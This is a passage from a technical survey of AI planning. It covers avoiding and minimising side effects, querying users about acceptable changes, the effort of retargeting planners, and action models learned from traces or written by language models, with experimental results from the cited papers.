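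A state can also be hopeless before φ becomes true. Suppose φ is "the vase is in the office or off the parcel". The initial state doesn't satisfy φ, but the robot can't deliver the parcel without making φ true. The search can establish this only by visiting all six states the robot can reach while avoiding φ. The robot moves among these states by opening and closing the door, lifting the parcel and putting it down, or walking to the office empty-handed.

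Steinmetz and colleagues call a set of states a φ-*trap* if the planner can't leave it, or reach the goal within it, without making φ true at some point. A planner that recognises a trap early can discard all its states at once. They found traps by starting from small combinations of facts and by learning from dead ends during the search. They also tried a method that groups similar states and checks whether every route to the goal passes through a group where φ is always true.

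They implemented all of this in the planner Fast Downward and allowed 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory per task. Some tasks came from six known domains, where they separated out avoid conditions that the original authors had written into the actions. For others, they took transport domains and forbade certain combinations of road segments. The numbers of tasks solved were:

| Method | Any plan (573 tasks) | Optimal plan (573 tasks) | Proof that no plan exists (290 tasks) |
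|---|---|---|---|
| Extra preconditions | 43 | 34 | 37 |
| Automaton | 93 | 110 | 40 |
| Derived predicate | 152 | not supported | 65 |
| Discarding states where φ is true | 271 | 192 | 83 |
| Discarding, with both kinds of trap | 279 | 198 | 139 |

The translations did badly partly because Fast Downward's standard way of rewriting the formulas can make them exponentially larger. Even the derived predicate, which largely avoids this, did worse than discarding states in almost every domain.

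Traps helped only slightly when a plan existed, but with them the planner proved 139 tasks impossible instead of 83. This matters for a robot that should refuse requests it can't safely fulfil, because it would otherwise keep searching. However, the researchers had designed the impossible tasks to depend heavily on the avoid condition, φ. In three of the six known domains, φ made a state hopeless only if φ was already true in it, so recognising hopeless states early couldn't help.

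### Someone has to name what matters

None of these methods determines what a user wants to protect. A constraint on unsaved files doesn't stop the softbot from changing who can read them, and a constraint that keeps the vase in its room still allows the robot to take it off the parcel. With variables, one constraint can cover every file on a disk, but the user still has to think of files and of the property to preserve.

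Klassen and colleagues warn that a problem's symbols may also be unable to represent a side effect. The parcel world, for example, has no fluent for breakage, so no constraint can forbid the robot from breaking the vase.

Steinmetz and colleagues suggest that a program could derive avoid conditions by analysing a domain for dangerous states in advance, but someone would still have to tell it what counts as dangerous. To protect things that nobody has named, a planner needs a more general standard, such as making as few unrequested changes as possible.

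## Computing plans with the fewest unrequested changes

Klassen and colleagues proposed a cautious rule that a robot should leave the world as close as possible to its initial state when nobody has said which changes are harmful. A *fluent side effect* is a fluent whose value at the end of the plan differs from its initial value, where the change isn't part of the goal. A plan is *fluent-preserving* if no other plan for the same goal has fewer fluent side effects.

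This rule is a preference, so it never makes a solvable task unsolvable. When constraints forbade changing either the vase's room or its place on the parcel, the robot had no plan. A planner that minimises changes still delivers the parcel, making only the unrequested changes it can't avoid.

### Turning side effects into costs

Many planners can already find the plan with the lowest total cost if each action has a cost. Klassen and colleagues therefore translate the original task into one where the cost of a plan is its number of fluent side effects:

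1. Every original action costs nothing.
2. A new action, *end*, becomes possible once the goal is true. After it, no original action is possible.
3. Each fluent outside the goal gets two new actions, which are possible only after *end*. One is free and requires the fluent to have its initial value. The other costs 1 and requires the fluent to have changed.
4. The new goal is that the planner has performed *end* and has checked off every such fluent with one of its two actions.

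The parcel world has six fluents outside the goal, so the translation adds 13 actions to the original eight. It also adds seven fluents, one for *end* and six to record the checks. The planner could otherwise do the six checks in 720 orders, so the researchers fix the order in advance to keep the search small.

In the version of the parcel world where a vase on the parcel moves with it, three of the possible plans compare as follows. To tidy up, the robot puts the parcel down, returns to the store and closes the door.

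| Plan | Steps before *end* | Fluent side effects | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver the parcel | 3 | robot-in-office, holding-parcel, door-open, vase-in-office | 4 |
| Deliver the parcel with the vase on it, then tidy up | 6 | vase-in-office | 1 |
| Set the vase aside, deliver the parcel, then tidy up | 7 | vase-on-parcel | 1 |

Every plan makes at least one unrequested change, because any delivery changes either the vase's room or its place on the parcel. The planner may return either of the last two plans. The number of changes doesn't show whether the owner would rather find the vase in another room or off the parcel.

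The tie also depends on how the author wrote the domain. If the author had used two fluents for the vase's location, vase-in-office and vase-in-store, moving the vase would count as two changes and the planner would set the vase aside instead, although the rooms and the vase are the same. Klassen and colleagues allow some fluents to count for more than others, so that a broken vase could outweigh an open door, but someone then has to choose the weights.

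Weights don't help with harms that the domain has no fluent for, such as breaking the vase. In *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar consider such gaps inevitable, whether a person or a machine produced the model. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) describes an agent that pushes a box over a rug without knowing that this is a problem. The paper proposes learning from the user's feedback and altering the environment.

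Comparing everything with the initial state also causes problems when other people act. Klassen and colleagues quote a warning from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) that an agent penalised for any distance from the initial state will resist changes that nature or other agents make. If a colleague switched on the lamp during the delivery, a robot that could reach the switch would turn it off again. The problem rarely arises in classical planning, which assumes that nobody else acts.

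### Changes weighed against extra steps

Because the original actions are free, the planner has no reason to avoid useless ones, and the robot might open and close the door ten times on the way. Pozanco, Morales and colleagues (2025), in *Planning with Minimal Disruption*, minimise a sum instead:

total cost = cost of the actions + ω × number of changed fluents

The weight ω makes one change count as much as ω units of action cost. The count of changes includes those the goal requires. Every plan for a given task makes those same changes, so the plan with the fewest changes overall also has the fewest unrequested ones.

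Suppose each action in the parcel world has a cost of 1. With ω = 1, the three-step plan totals 3 + 5 = 8 and the six-step plan totals 6 + 2 = 8, because each tidying step adds one action and undoes one change. The robot tidies up if ω is above 1, but if ω is below 1 it leaves the door open and stays in the office with the parcel in its grip. The seven-step plan totals 7 + 2 = 9. It leaves as many changes as the six-step plan, so its total is one higher whatever the value of ω. The robot therefore prefers the six-step plan, which moves the vase, but only because moving the vase saves a step.

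Pozanco and colleagues tested an exact translation, similar to that of Klassen and colleagues, and an approximate one. The approximate version adds no actions, but raises the cost of each existing action by ω for every fluent that the action sets to something other than its initial value. Restoring the fluent later does not remove this added cost, so restoring fluents after the goal is reached never lowers a plan's total cost. With ω = 1, the three-step plan still costs 8, but the six-step plan now costs 11.

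They ran both on 1,847 benchmark tasks with LM-Cut, a configuration of Fast Downward that finds minimum-cost plans. LM-Cut solved 948 of the original tasks. With ω = 1, it solved 893 in the approximate version and 123 in the exact version. The exact version could take between ten and 100,000 times as long as ordinary planning.

Depending on ω, the exact version's plan made fewer changes than the lowest-cost plan in only 10 to 37 per cent of the tasks that the planner solved both ways. In one satellite task, the lowest-cost plan had a cost of 9 and made eight changes, while a plan with a cost of 12 made three.

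### What other agents can still do

Klassen and colleagues argue that whether a change is harmful often depends on whom it affects. A robot that keeps a screwdriver after its task may benefit from having it to hand, but nobody else can use it. They therefore consider what another agent could do after the robot has finished:

- A plan has a *goal side effect* on an agent if the agent could have reached a certain goal before the plan but can't reach it afterwards by any means.
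- A plan has a *policy side effect* if the agent could have reached the goal by following a particular policy, a rule that assigns actions to states, and that policy no longer works.

Every goal side effect is also a policy side effect for any policy that would have reached the goal. A policy side effect is not always a goal side effect, because the agent may still be able to reach the goal another way.

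Their main example is a truck that must drive to a factory and leaves oil in every cell it touches. Animals can't enter oily cells. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to reach a fountain. If the truck takes the direct route, it blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells, and a suitable plan leaves only the wood unreachable. The raccoon can still get to the fountain, but not by its original route, so the plan has a policy side effect on the raccoon but no goal side effect.

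The user supplies a weighted list of goals or policies to protect, and the planner minimises the total weight of those it spoils. A weight can represent the probability that someone will pursue the goal next or the importance of keeping that option open.

In the parcel world, a colleague might want the vase to be in the store or on the parcel. If the colleague can't move the vase, each of the two tidy plans makes one of these goals impossible, and the planner uses the weights to choose between them. If the colleague can carry the vase back and put it on the parcel, neither plan has a goal side effect.

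The user now has to list other people's goals instead of fluents. Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that a robot might disrupt the environment further to protect the listed goals, and so spoil unlisted ones. Their method also accounts for only the next goal someone pursues.

### Checking policies and goals

The translation for policies also uses an *end* action followed by checks. The user gives a plan for each protected goal, and the program regresses the goal through the last step of that plan, the last two steps, and so on. This produces the same kind of conditions as PLANEX's kernels. If one of these conditions is true when the robot finishes, the policy still works and the check adds no penalty. Otherwise, the check adds the policy's weight as a penalty.

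Protecting goals is harder because the planner must check whether each goal can still be reached. A *clone* action first copies the final state of the robot's plan. The planner then searches for a way to reach the first protected goal using the other agent's actions. If it doesn't reach the goal, it adds the goal's weight to the solution's total. A *reset* action restores the copied state before the planner tries the next goal. The solution with the lowest total therefore contains the robot's plan and a plan for every goal that is still reachable.

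### Experiments with trucks, aircraft, painters and hoists

Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues tested the truck example and three domains from planning competitions. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* describes how they turned the aircraft in zenotravel, the painting robots in floortile and the hoists in storage into separate agents. These agents can get in each other's way; in floortile, for example, no robot can stand on a painted tile.

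The researchers used the LM-Cut configuration of Fast Downward for everything except goal-preserving plans. The translation for those plans needs conditional effects, so they used the LAMA configuration instead and let it run to completion. They set all weights to 1. Each table cell gives the number of side effects under ordinary planning, then under fluent-preserving planning. In the last two columns, a third number gives the side effects under the method designed for that column's type of side effect.

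| Problem | Fluent side effects | Policy side effects | Goal side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17, 13 | 3, 3, 1 | 3, 3, 1 |
| zenotravel b | 5, 5 | 2, 2, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| floortile a | 6, 2 | 4, 3, 0 | 0, 1, 0 |
| floortile c | 5, 1 | 8, 5, 1 | 1, 0, 0 |
| storage a | 5, 5 | 5, 5, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
| storage c | 14, 10 | 3, 3, 3 | 2, 0, 0 |

In the wildlife problem, the fluent-preserving plan made four fewer changes than the ordinary plan but still blocked all three of the animals' goals. In the first floortile problem, it again made four fewer changes but blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left reachable, so a plan with fewer changes can do more harm. In storage c and floortile c, however, minimising changes was enough to remove all the goal side effects. The researchers warn that these results depend heavily on the domain.

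Avoiding side effects took at least ten times as long as ordinary planning, including translation time. For the wildlife problem, ordinary planning took 0.5 seconds in total, while the fluent-preserving plan took 21, the policy-preserving plan 7 and the goal-preserving plan 39. Irrelevant objects increased the time further. When the researchers tripled the number of non-agent objects in storage c, the time for the fluent-preserving plan rose from 8 to 213 seconds, while ordinary planning still took 0.4.

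### Asking the user

A robot can also ask the user which changes are acceptable. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) sorts the features of the environment into those the robot may change, those it must not change, and those it doesn't know whether it may change. The robot leaves the features in the third group alone until the user answers. The method works in a Markov decision process, a planning model with rewards in which actions may have uncertain outcomes.

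The program first discards questions whose answers can't matter. A feature is relevant only if the robot's best policy would change it under some combination of answers. In one example, a robot has to turn off a switch, and a carpet, boxes and doors lie along its possible routes. The program never needs to ask about one box and one door, because no best route disturbs them.

The robot may then interrupt the user once, to ask about at most *k* features. Zhang and colleagues choose the question with the smallest *maximum regret*, which is the most the robot could lose by asking it instead of a better question of the same size, whatever the user turns out to allow.

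They compared methods on 1,500 randomly generated grids, each with ten carpets that the robot might or might not be allowed to dirty. Their algorithm found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, and it was faster than that search as *k* grew. A greedy method often did equally well when *k* was small. It fell furthest behind when the robot could ask about four carpets and all ten were relevant.

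The 2018 method improves on a safe policy that the robot already knows. In the parcel world, no such policy exists if the robot may change neither the vase's room nor its place on the parcel. In *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh start without a known safe policy and try to find one, or prove that none exists, with as few questions as possible. Here the robot could ask whether the vase may go to the office and, if not, whether it may take the vase off the parcel. A yes to either question settles the tie that counting left open. If both answers are no, the robot can't deliver the parcel safely.

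The user doesn't have to foresee these changes, since the robot asks about them. This matters because people may not bother to forbid what they think is impossible, such as a robot jumping onto a table (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024, *Expectation Alignment*). But the robot can ask only about features in its model, so it would never ask whether it may break the vase.

### Changes in what people believe

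A robot can also cause trouble by changing what people know. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines the term in its title as changes in someone's knowledge or beliefs that the objective didn't specify. If the robot moves the vase to another room while the vase's owner is out, the owner will look for it in the wrong room. Giving someone a true belief can also do harm, for example by spoiling a surprise party.

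The 2023 paper tests a remedy in a simulated kitchen using reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards. A robot takes utensils from one cupboard and dishes from another, cooks a meal and puts everything away. Then a person comes in, who hasn't seen what the robot did and can't see inside closed cupboards. The robot gets an extra reward based on how well the person can be expected to do afterwards, given what they have observed.

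With this reward, the robot returned each item to its original cupboard, which took four more steps. Without the reward, it put everything in the nearest cupboard. A person who wanted the dishes then lost seven points searching for them, and one who checked only one cupboard never found them. A third robot, trained as if people could see everything, put the dishes and utensils in the cupboard that was easier for the person to reach. A person who wanted the utensils then lost one point because they looked in the old place first.

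In another test, a sign warned that the floor was wet. The other two robots knocked the sign over on their way through, and the person slipped. The robot with the new reward went around the sign.

The researchers wrote the possible human policies by hand, but a robot in a real kitchen would have to learn them. The reward also doesn't penalise false beliefs as such. If the owner wrongly believes that the vase is still in the store but never goes to look for it, the robot's reward doesn't fall.

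## What it costs to give a planner a new task

A general planner is supposed to make new tasks easy to set up, because the user keeps the search program and changes only its input. How much of the input the user has to change depends mostly on whether the existing fluents can express the new goal.

### Counting the pairs to check

The simplest kind of *retargeting*, giving the same planner a different goal, uses fluents already in the domain file. A user who wants the vase in the office replaces (parcel-in-office) with (vase-in-office) in the last line of the problem file, without reviewing the actions again. A goal can require each fluent to be true, require it to be false or leave it open, so the user can set 3⁷ − 1 = 2,186 goals in this way with the seven fluents of the parcel world. No plan can achieve the 729 goals that require the lamp to be on.

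The goal "the vase is dry" needs a new fluent, vase-dry, and the author has to go through all eight actions again, checking whether each can make the vase wet or dry and whether a wet vase changes what the action does. Set-vase-aside might put the vase on a damp floor, and a wet vase might slide off the parcel on the way to the office. Under the STRIPS assumption, the author writes nothing for an action if neither is true, but still has to check. If the vase may be wet at the start, the domain also needs an action for drying it, and the author has to check that action against all eight fluents.

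The parcel domain doesn't help with a robot that waters plants in a greenhouse, so the author has to write a new domain from scratch. The following table shows the number of action-fluent pairs the author has to consider. The last column is for the household robot with 100 actions and 1,000 fluents.

| Change | Parcel world | Household robot |
|---|---|---|
| New goal over existing fluents | 0 | 0 |
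| One new fluent | 8 | 100 |
| One new action | 7 | 1,000 |
| New domain of the same size | 56 | 100,000 |

Variables keep these numbers down. If the author writes actions that apply to any parcel, a user can add a hundred parcels by listing them in the problem file. This works as long as the new parcels behave like the old one, but a parcel that is too heavy to lift needs another fluent. Derived predicates also help, because a term that the author can define from existing fluents needs only one rule and adds no new pairs. "Dry" can't be defined this way, because the fluents for rooms, doors and lamps don't determine whether a vase is wet.

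### An old mistake and a new goal

The figure of zero for a new goal assumes that the existing pairs are right. In the original table of actions, carry-parcel-to-office doesn't move the vase, even when the vase is on the parcel. This mistake never prevented a delivery, but when the goal is vase-in-office, the planner reports that no plan exists, although the robot could get the vase there by carrying the parcel.

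Whether a delivery succeeds depends on only four fluents: the robot's room, the parcel's room, the door and whether the robot is holding the parcel. These account for 32 of the 56 pairs, so a thousand successful deliveries would be no evidence that the other 24 are correct. Getting the vase to the office depends on two more fluents, so it relies on 16 pairs that no delivery has tested.

### What the General Problem Solver needed

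Allen Newell, J. C. Shaw and Herbert Simon had already tried to separate search from subject matter in the General Problem Solver (GPS), which they began in 1957. *A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) describes a version whose core deals only with abstract "objects" and "operators". A programmer has to supply everything specific to one class of problems in a *task environment*.

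GPS compares the current object with the goal object and picks out a difference. It then consults a *table of connections*, which lists the operators relevant to each difference. If it can't yet apply an operator, it sets up a subgoal to make that possible. In the parcel world, one difference would be "the parcel is in the wrong room", and the table would connect it with carry-parcel-to-office.

Besides the operators, the programmer had to write the differences, rank them by difficulty and fill in the table of connections. GPS also needed routines for reading, comparing and printing the objects of each task environment. Newell gives approximate sizes in words of computer memory:

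| Part of the program | Words |
|---|---|
| Core | 4,700 |
| Task environment for symbolic logic | 2,100 |
| Task environment for missionaries and cannibals | 900 |

The logic environment, at nearly half the size of the core, served a whole class of problems. The other environment served a single puzzle.

Newell also worked out what it would take to add trigonometric identities, which he chose because they resemble logic. His list for the new environment has 11 entries. Six could reuse existing lists and routines, and five would be new, including the operators and the table of connections. One operator, which simplifies expressions such as *x* + *x*, needed its own program, and an earlier version of that program was about 200 instructions long. The programmer also had to decide early on whether a minus sign joins two terms or belongs to one, because other entries depended on that choice.

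Newell warned that adding a task environment still required "an intimate knowledge of the way GPS works". Even in this easy case he expected some conceptual errors as well as programming errors, and he thought chess would be much more intricate. Task representation soon became a subject of its own, which Ernst and Newell (1967) took up in *Some issues of representation in a general problem solver*.

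Modern planners have removed part of this work. The differences, their ranking and the table of connections all guide the search, and a modern planner computes that guidance from the add and delete lists. The author no longer has to supply what McCarthy and Hayes call the heuristic part for each task, but someone still has to describe the operators correctly, which is the epistemological part.

Newell's figures measure the length of finished programs, and the pair counts measure how much there is to check. Neither measures the hours an engineer spends writing, testing and correcting a domain, which a buyer of a planner would want to know.

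### Elaboration tolerance

In the puzzle that took up 900 words of GPS, three missionaries and three cannibals want to cross a river in a boat that holds two. If the cannibals outnumber the missionaries on either bank, they eat the missionaries. Saul Amarel described each state with three digits, for the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the first bank. The puzzle starts at 331 and ends at 000, and the solution takes 11 crossings. There are only 32 states, so a student can easily write a program that finds the solution.

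McCarthy (2003), in *Elaboration Tolerance*, a revision of a paper from 1998, used about 20 variants of the puzzle to test how well a description survives changes. A formalism is *elaboration tolerant* to the extent that people can adapt a description to new circumstances without starting again. English does well by this standard, since a sentence or two is enough to explain each variant to someone who knows the puzzle. Amarel's digits do badly, as these variants show:

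- **There are four missionaries and four cannibals.** This makes the puzzle unsolvable. The programmer only has to replace some 3s with 4s, but has to know which ones. In ordinary logic, adding the sentence "there are four" to a theory that says there are three produces a contradiction.
- **There is one oar on each bank.** One person can row with one oar, but a boat with two people needs both. A person sees that a cannibal can fetch the second oar first, which leaves the original puzzle. The three digits have no place for oars, so the programmer has to extend the states and revise every kind of boatload, just as a fluent for dryness requires a check of every action.
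- **Three missionaries alone with a cannibal can convert him.** Being a missionary now has to be a fluent. If the language treats missionaries and cannibals as fixed types of object, it can't express the change at all.

In another variant, one of the missionaries is Jesus Christ, who can walk on water. McCarthy first handled this by changing the axiom about the boat's capacity so that Jesus doesn't count. He called such a change "education by brain surgery", because it requires knowing exactly how someone wrote the axiom. He could instead add the axiom that any group able to cross can still cross if Jesus joins it. This leaves the old axioms unchanged, but he wrote that it "seems to be a cheat", since it doesn't mention walking on water.

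McCarthy (1988) had already posed the variant with the oars in draft notes, next to examples about travel. In one example, a newspaper reports that a summit meeting is about to start in Moscow, and an experienced travel agent may send a client through another city. A planner could do the same only if its domain connected summits with travel.

McCarthy wanted a logic in which every such change can be made by adding a sentence, and he acknowledged that he hadn't achieved this. He linked the aim to two older problems, saying that a good solution to the qualification problem should tolerate new preconditions and a good solution to the ramification problem should tolerate new effects. By this test, PDDL is only partly tolerant. Adding a bridge requires one new action and no changes to the old ones, but adding oars requires editing every action that uses the boat.

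Once someone has correctly described the missionaries and cannibals puzzle to a planner, changing the numbers takes almost no work. McCarthy wrote that if the boat holds three, four missionaries and four cannibals can cross but five of each can't. Joohyung Lee later showed that five of each can. A search program would have found the crossing that McCarthy missed.

Adding details to a task can also make the search for a plan harder. In one variant, the travellers wear different hats and may swap them. Any plan for the original puzzle remains valid, but a program now has to consider useless swaps in every state. McCarthy thought that a user should be able to tell the program to look for a plan without swaps, and that it should then find one as easily as in the original puzzle.

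### Can the search be separated from its goal?

Some writers on AI safety hope that trained AI systems will contain a search process that people can retarget in the same way. John Wentworth proposes this in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* and calls it "Just Retarget the Search". He assumes that the system has a general search process that takes its goal as an input, and that its internal concepts match human ones well enough. Researchers would find the search process and the concept for what they want, then make that concept the goal of the search. This resembles replacing the goal on the last line of a planner's problem file, but no person wrote the trained system's goal, so researchers would first have to find where the system represents it.

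A commenter objected that search depends on heuristics, the estimates that guide it, and that these are specific to the setting and the goal, so a new goal would require a new heuristic. Wentworth answered that a program can generate heuristics by relaxing the problem. In a maze, for example, ignoring the walls gives the straight-line distance, a useful estimate for any start and finish.

Classical planners support Wentworth's answer, since ignoring delete lists is a relaxation of this kind and works for any goal in any domain. But a general heuristic may be much weaker than a specialised one. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish. If its goal were to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its endgame tables and its methods for judging whether a move helps to win would be useless. Stockfish could still search, but it would play the new game badly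 until someone built new heuristics. Similarly, a conventional planner may fail to find a plan even when the task is described correctly.

Wentworth also pointed out that people can take on very varied tasks, such as finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice or shipping books abroad by Christmas. But people given such tasks already know a great deal about houses, parcels and each other. The examples show that it takes little effort to give a new goal to someone who has a rich model of the world, but not how much effort it took to build that model.

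He didn't claim that retargeting settles which goal to choose. He expected researchers would have to write the target in the system's own "concept-language" and warned that a slightly wrong target could be disastrous in a superintelligent system. *The pointer resolution problem* adds the objection that even if the system has concepts for what people care about, they may be very fuzzy. A fluent in a PDDL file is at least true or false, but its name can still mislead a user about what it stands for.

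### Models written for their goals

Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, argue that planning has looked safer than it is because the same people usually wrote the model and the goal. The two were then "in harmony": the goal covered exactly the parts of the modelled state that the author wanted to change, and the model might include only the effects that mattered for that goal. Someone who uses a model from elsewhere, such as one that a program has learned from data, loses this match. They describe six ways in which a user may then leave something out of the goal, which the parcel world can illustrate:

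- The model is accurate, but the user doesn't think of a side effect. An author who had to describe the vase would probably have thought about what happens to it.
- The user misunderstands what a fluent refers to. If "small" in the model applies only to things under ten centimetres, a rule that protects small objects may not cover the vase.
- The user doesn't know that the model has a fluent for breakage, and so never mentions it.
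- The model has no such fluent, so the user can't mention it.
- The model wrongly implies that carrying the parcel can't move the vase, and the user relies on this. Here, even a goal that forbids moving the vase wouldn't help.
- The user expects the planner to have common sense, as a human helper would, and considers it unnecessary to say that vases shouldn't break.

A larger model also has an advantage: if it includes breakage, a planner can detect that a plan would break the vase and look for another, even if the user never thought of the vase. Klassen and colleagues therefore want learning programs to record more of an action's effects than a particular task requires. They also discuss letting the user choose from several different plans. A user who knows about the vase could then reject a plan that endangers it, even if the model has no fluent for breakage, though comparing plans takes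 time.

This is a position paper without experiments, so it doesn't measure how often users underspecify goals for models they didn't write. The standard planning competitions can't measure this either, because they treat each goal as a complete statement of what the user wants. Not all of the six cases depend on learning, because anyone who sets a new goal in a colleague's hand-written domain can overlook a fluent or misread its name.

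### Fewer models, more to rule out

Checking the household robot's domain means considering 100,000 pairs, while a separate domain the size of the parcel world takes 56. If an author wrote a new small domain for every task, the total would pass 100,000 only at the 1,786th task. By this rough calculation, a general model has to serve that many tasks before it saves any checking, unless the small domains can share actions.

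A goal also leaves the fluents it doesn't mention free to change. The delivery goal mentions one fluent, which leaves six others in the parcel world and 999 in the household robot's domain. If the user has to decide about each of these separately, every task in the large domain takes 999 decisions. Writing a new small domain takes 56 pairs and six decisions, or 62 items. If every item is equally hard, reusing the large domain would always take more work than writing a new small one for each task.

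Specifying a task in the small domain seems to take so little work partly because the domain leaves out most of the questions, such as whether the robot may break the vase. The large domain can include these questions, but the user then has to answer them.

Users can avoid most of the 999 decisions by setting don't-disturb constraints that persist across tasks, or by using a planner that minimises changes and asks the user about any it can't avoid. For the parcel delivery, such a planner leaves the user with one decision, about the vase.

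## Action models learned from data or supplied by language models

An author who writes the household robot's domain by hand has to consider 100,000 pairs of actions and fluents. Some programs can now do part of this work by learning the actions from records of earlier plans, and others use a language model to write the PDDL files from an English description.

### Learning from plans that worked

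A *trace* is a record of a plan's execution, with the state before and after each action. In *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, Juba, Le and Stern (2021) learn a domain from traces left by a person or another agent. They assume that the planner can't experiment, because the consequences of a failed action would be too serious. They therefore want a *safe* model, which permits an action in a state only if the action is possible there and has exactly the predicted result.

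The learner works with *literals*, which are fluents and their negations. It starts by assuming that every action requires every literal and has no effects. It then corrects this using each observed step:

- If a literal was false before the action, it isn't a precondition.
- If a literal was false after the action, it isn't an effect.
- If a literal was false before the action and true after it, it must be an effect.

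The last rule relies on the STRIPS assumption, since it attributes every change to the action. If a colleague switches on the lamp while the robot is carrying the parcel, the learner records "lamp on" as an effect of carrying. Learning from traces therefore doesn't solve the frame problem. It also can't add a fluent for breakage if the traces don't record breakage.

### Two deliveries

Suppose that a vase standing on the parcel travels with it, and that the learner receives two traces from the parcel world. In the first, the robot carries out the usual three-step plan from the usual initial state. In the second, the door is already open and the lamp is on, so the robot only lifts the parcel and carries it. The vase is on the parcel both times. The learner arrives at this model:

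| Action | Times observed | Learned preconditions | Learned effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| open-door | 1 | robot, parcel and vase in store; vase on parcel; hands empty; door closed; lamp off | door open |
| lift-parcel | 2 | robot, parcel and vase in store; vase on parcel; hands empty; door open | parcel held |
| carry-parcel-to-office | 2 | robot, parcel and vase in store; vase on parcel; parcel held; door open | robot, parcel and vase in office |
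| the other five | 0 | all 14 literals | none |

The lamp was off in one trace and on in the other, so the learner has dropped the lamp's state from the preconditions for lifting and carrying. The robot opened the door only once, with the lamp off, so the model still requires the lamp to be off for opening the door. The five actions that appear in neither trace are impossible in this model, because their preconditions include both a fluent and its negation, and no state contains both.

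The model is far too strict. It rules out lifting the parcel before opening the door, and opening the door while the lamp is on. But every plan it allows will work.

The robot can carry the parcel without the vase, so the learner might drop "vase on parcel" as a condition for carrying. The model would then predict that the vase goes to the office even after the robot has set it aside. A planner asked to bring the vase to the office could then produce a plan that leaves it in the store.

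The same reasoning applies to any literal that was true every time the robot performed a particular action. At least one model that fits the traces requires that literal, and that model may be the real one, so a learner that guarantees safety has to keep the literal as a precondition. Juba and colleagues show that their method yields the least restrictive model that anyone can prove safe from the traces. The planner may still fail to find plans for tasks that the robot could carry out.

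Learning is faster when actions have variables, because the learner can then apply what it learns from lifting one parcel to all parcels. In tests on 12 competition domains, the method recovered the real model from at most two traces. The number of traces it needs grows with the size of the domain file and doesn't depend on the number of objects. But the method assumes that the traces show every fluent and that each action has one outcome and no conditional effects.

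A third trace from the parcel world, in which the robot sets the vase aside before the delivery, would violate the last assumption. The vase would still be in the store afterwards, so "vase in office" couldn't be an effect of carrying. But the first two traces imply that it must be, so no plain STRIPS action would fit all three.

*Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (2024) extends the method to such actions and proves a limit on any safe learner. The proof uses problems in which each goal needs its own action. A safe model can't permit an action whose goal never came up in the training examples, so the learner has to see at least three quarters of the possible goals to reach the required success rate. When a planner is retargeted, a safe model learned from old tasks may therefore be useless for goals that nobody has pursued before.

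### Learning from less

The states between actions are often unrecorded, but two older programs, ARMS and LOCM, can work without them. According to *Learning STRIPS Action Models with Classical Planning* (2019), ARMS turns the example plans into a large set of constraints and searches for a model that satisfies as many as possible. LOCM needs only the action sequences, and it compensates for having no information about fluents by assuming that the domain is of a certain kind.

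A learned action model can satisfy most constraints and still produce no working plans. *Representation Learning for Classical Planning from Partially Observed Traces* (2019) reports that, in a test on a logistics domain, ARMS learned that loading a truck turns the truck's location into an airport. The planner then sent planes to the city centre, and none of its plans worked. The paper's own method had trouble with preconditions. If the learner kept every fact that had been false before an action as a condition, learning from a few examples made the preconditions too strict to satisfy. Ignoring those facts made the preconditions too weak, so the planner could choose impossible actions.

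In *Learning Action Models from Disordered and Noisy Plan Traces* (2019), all three methods became more accurate with more traces. ARMS was generally the least accurate on traces with errors and actions in the wrong order.

### Language models as authors

A language model may contain knowledge that no trace shows, such as that a ring can't leave a peg while another ring is on top of it. *PDDLCoder* (Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to write both PDDL files. The system receives a short description of the setting with the names of the actions, and another with the objects, initial state and goal of one task. It does not receive the fluents, preconditions or effects.

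The language model drafts the files and then decides for itself which tools to use next, for up to 50 rounds:

- A validation program lists syntax errors with their line numbers.
- Fast Downward looks for a plan and, if the task is unsolvable, reports details such as how many facts it could reach.
- A second language model compares the plan with the English description and points out steps that make no sense. It doesn't see the PDDL files, so that it judges the plan and not the code.

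To test the result, the researchers ran each plan in a simulator that the system couldn't consult while writing. Their benchmark has 711 problems in 23 domains, but the published scores come from 106 problems in four domains that they had set aside. These are the results for three of the six language models they tried:

| Outcome | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Gemma 4 31b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
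| No valid PDDL | 0 | 8 | 26 |
| Valid PDDL, but no plan | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Plan fails in the simulator | 9 | 31 | 21 |
| Plan works | 95 | 65 | 56 |

With DeepSeek v4 Flash, 89.6 per cent of the problems ended in a working plan. Fast Downward found a plan for almost every valid pair of files, but with Gemma nearly a third of these plans failed.

The domain with rings and pegs shows that the system gets missing preconditions from its second language model. The description doesn't mention that only the top ring on a peg can move, and the models often wrote a domain without this condition. The second model could notice the mistake in the plan. When the researchers removed that model, the success rate in this domain fell from 93 to 40 per cent. In the Tower of Hanoi domain, however, the system did slightly better without it. The researchers ran each configuration only once, so small differences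 may be due to chance.

Planning directly sometimes solved more problems than writing PDDL. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 74.5 per cent of the problems when it reasoned step by step and wrote the plan itself. Two earlier systems for writing PDDL, which Laule and colleagues adapted to the same model, solved 45.3 and 34.9 per cent.

### Valid, solvable and faithful

A language model can get an action wrong in ways that different tests catch. Suppose it writes carry-parcel-to-office for the world in which the vase travels with the parcel:

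| Mistake in the action | Valid PDDL? | Plan found? | Parcel delivered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| misspells holding-parcel | no | no | no |
| requires the lamp to be on | yes | no | no |
| doesn't require an open door | yes | yes | no |
| leaves out the vase's move | yes | yes | yes |

In the third row, the planner leaves out open-door, and the robot walks into a closed door.

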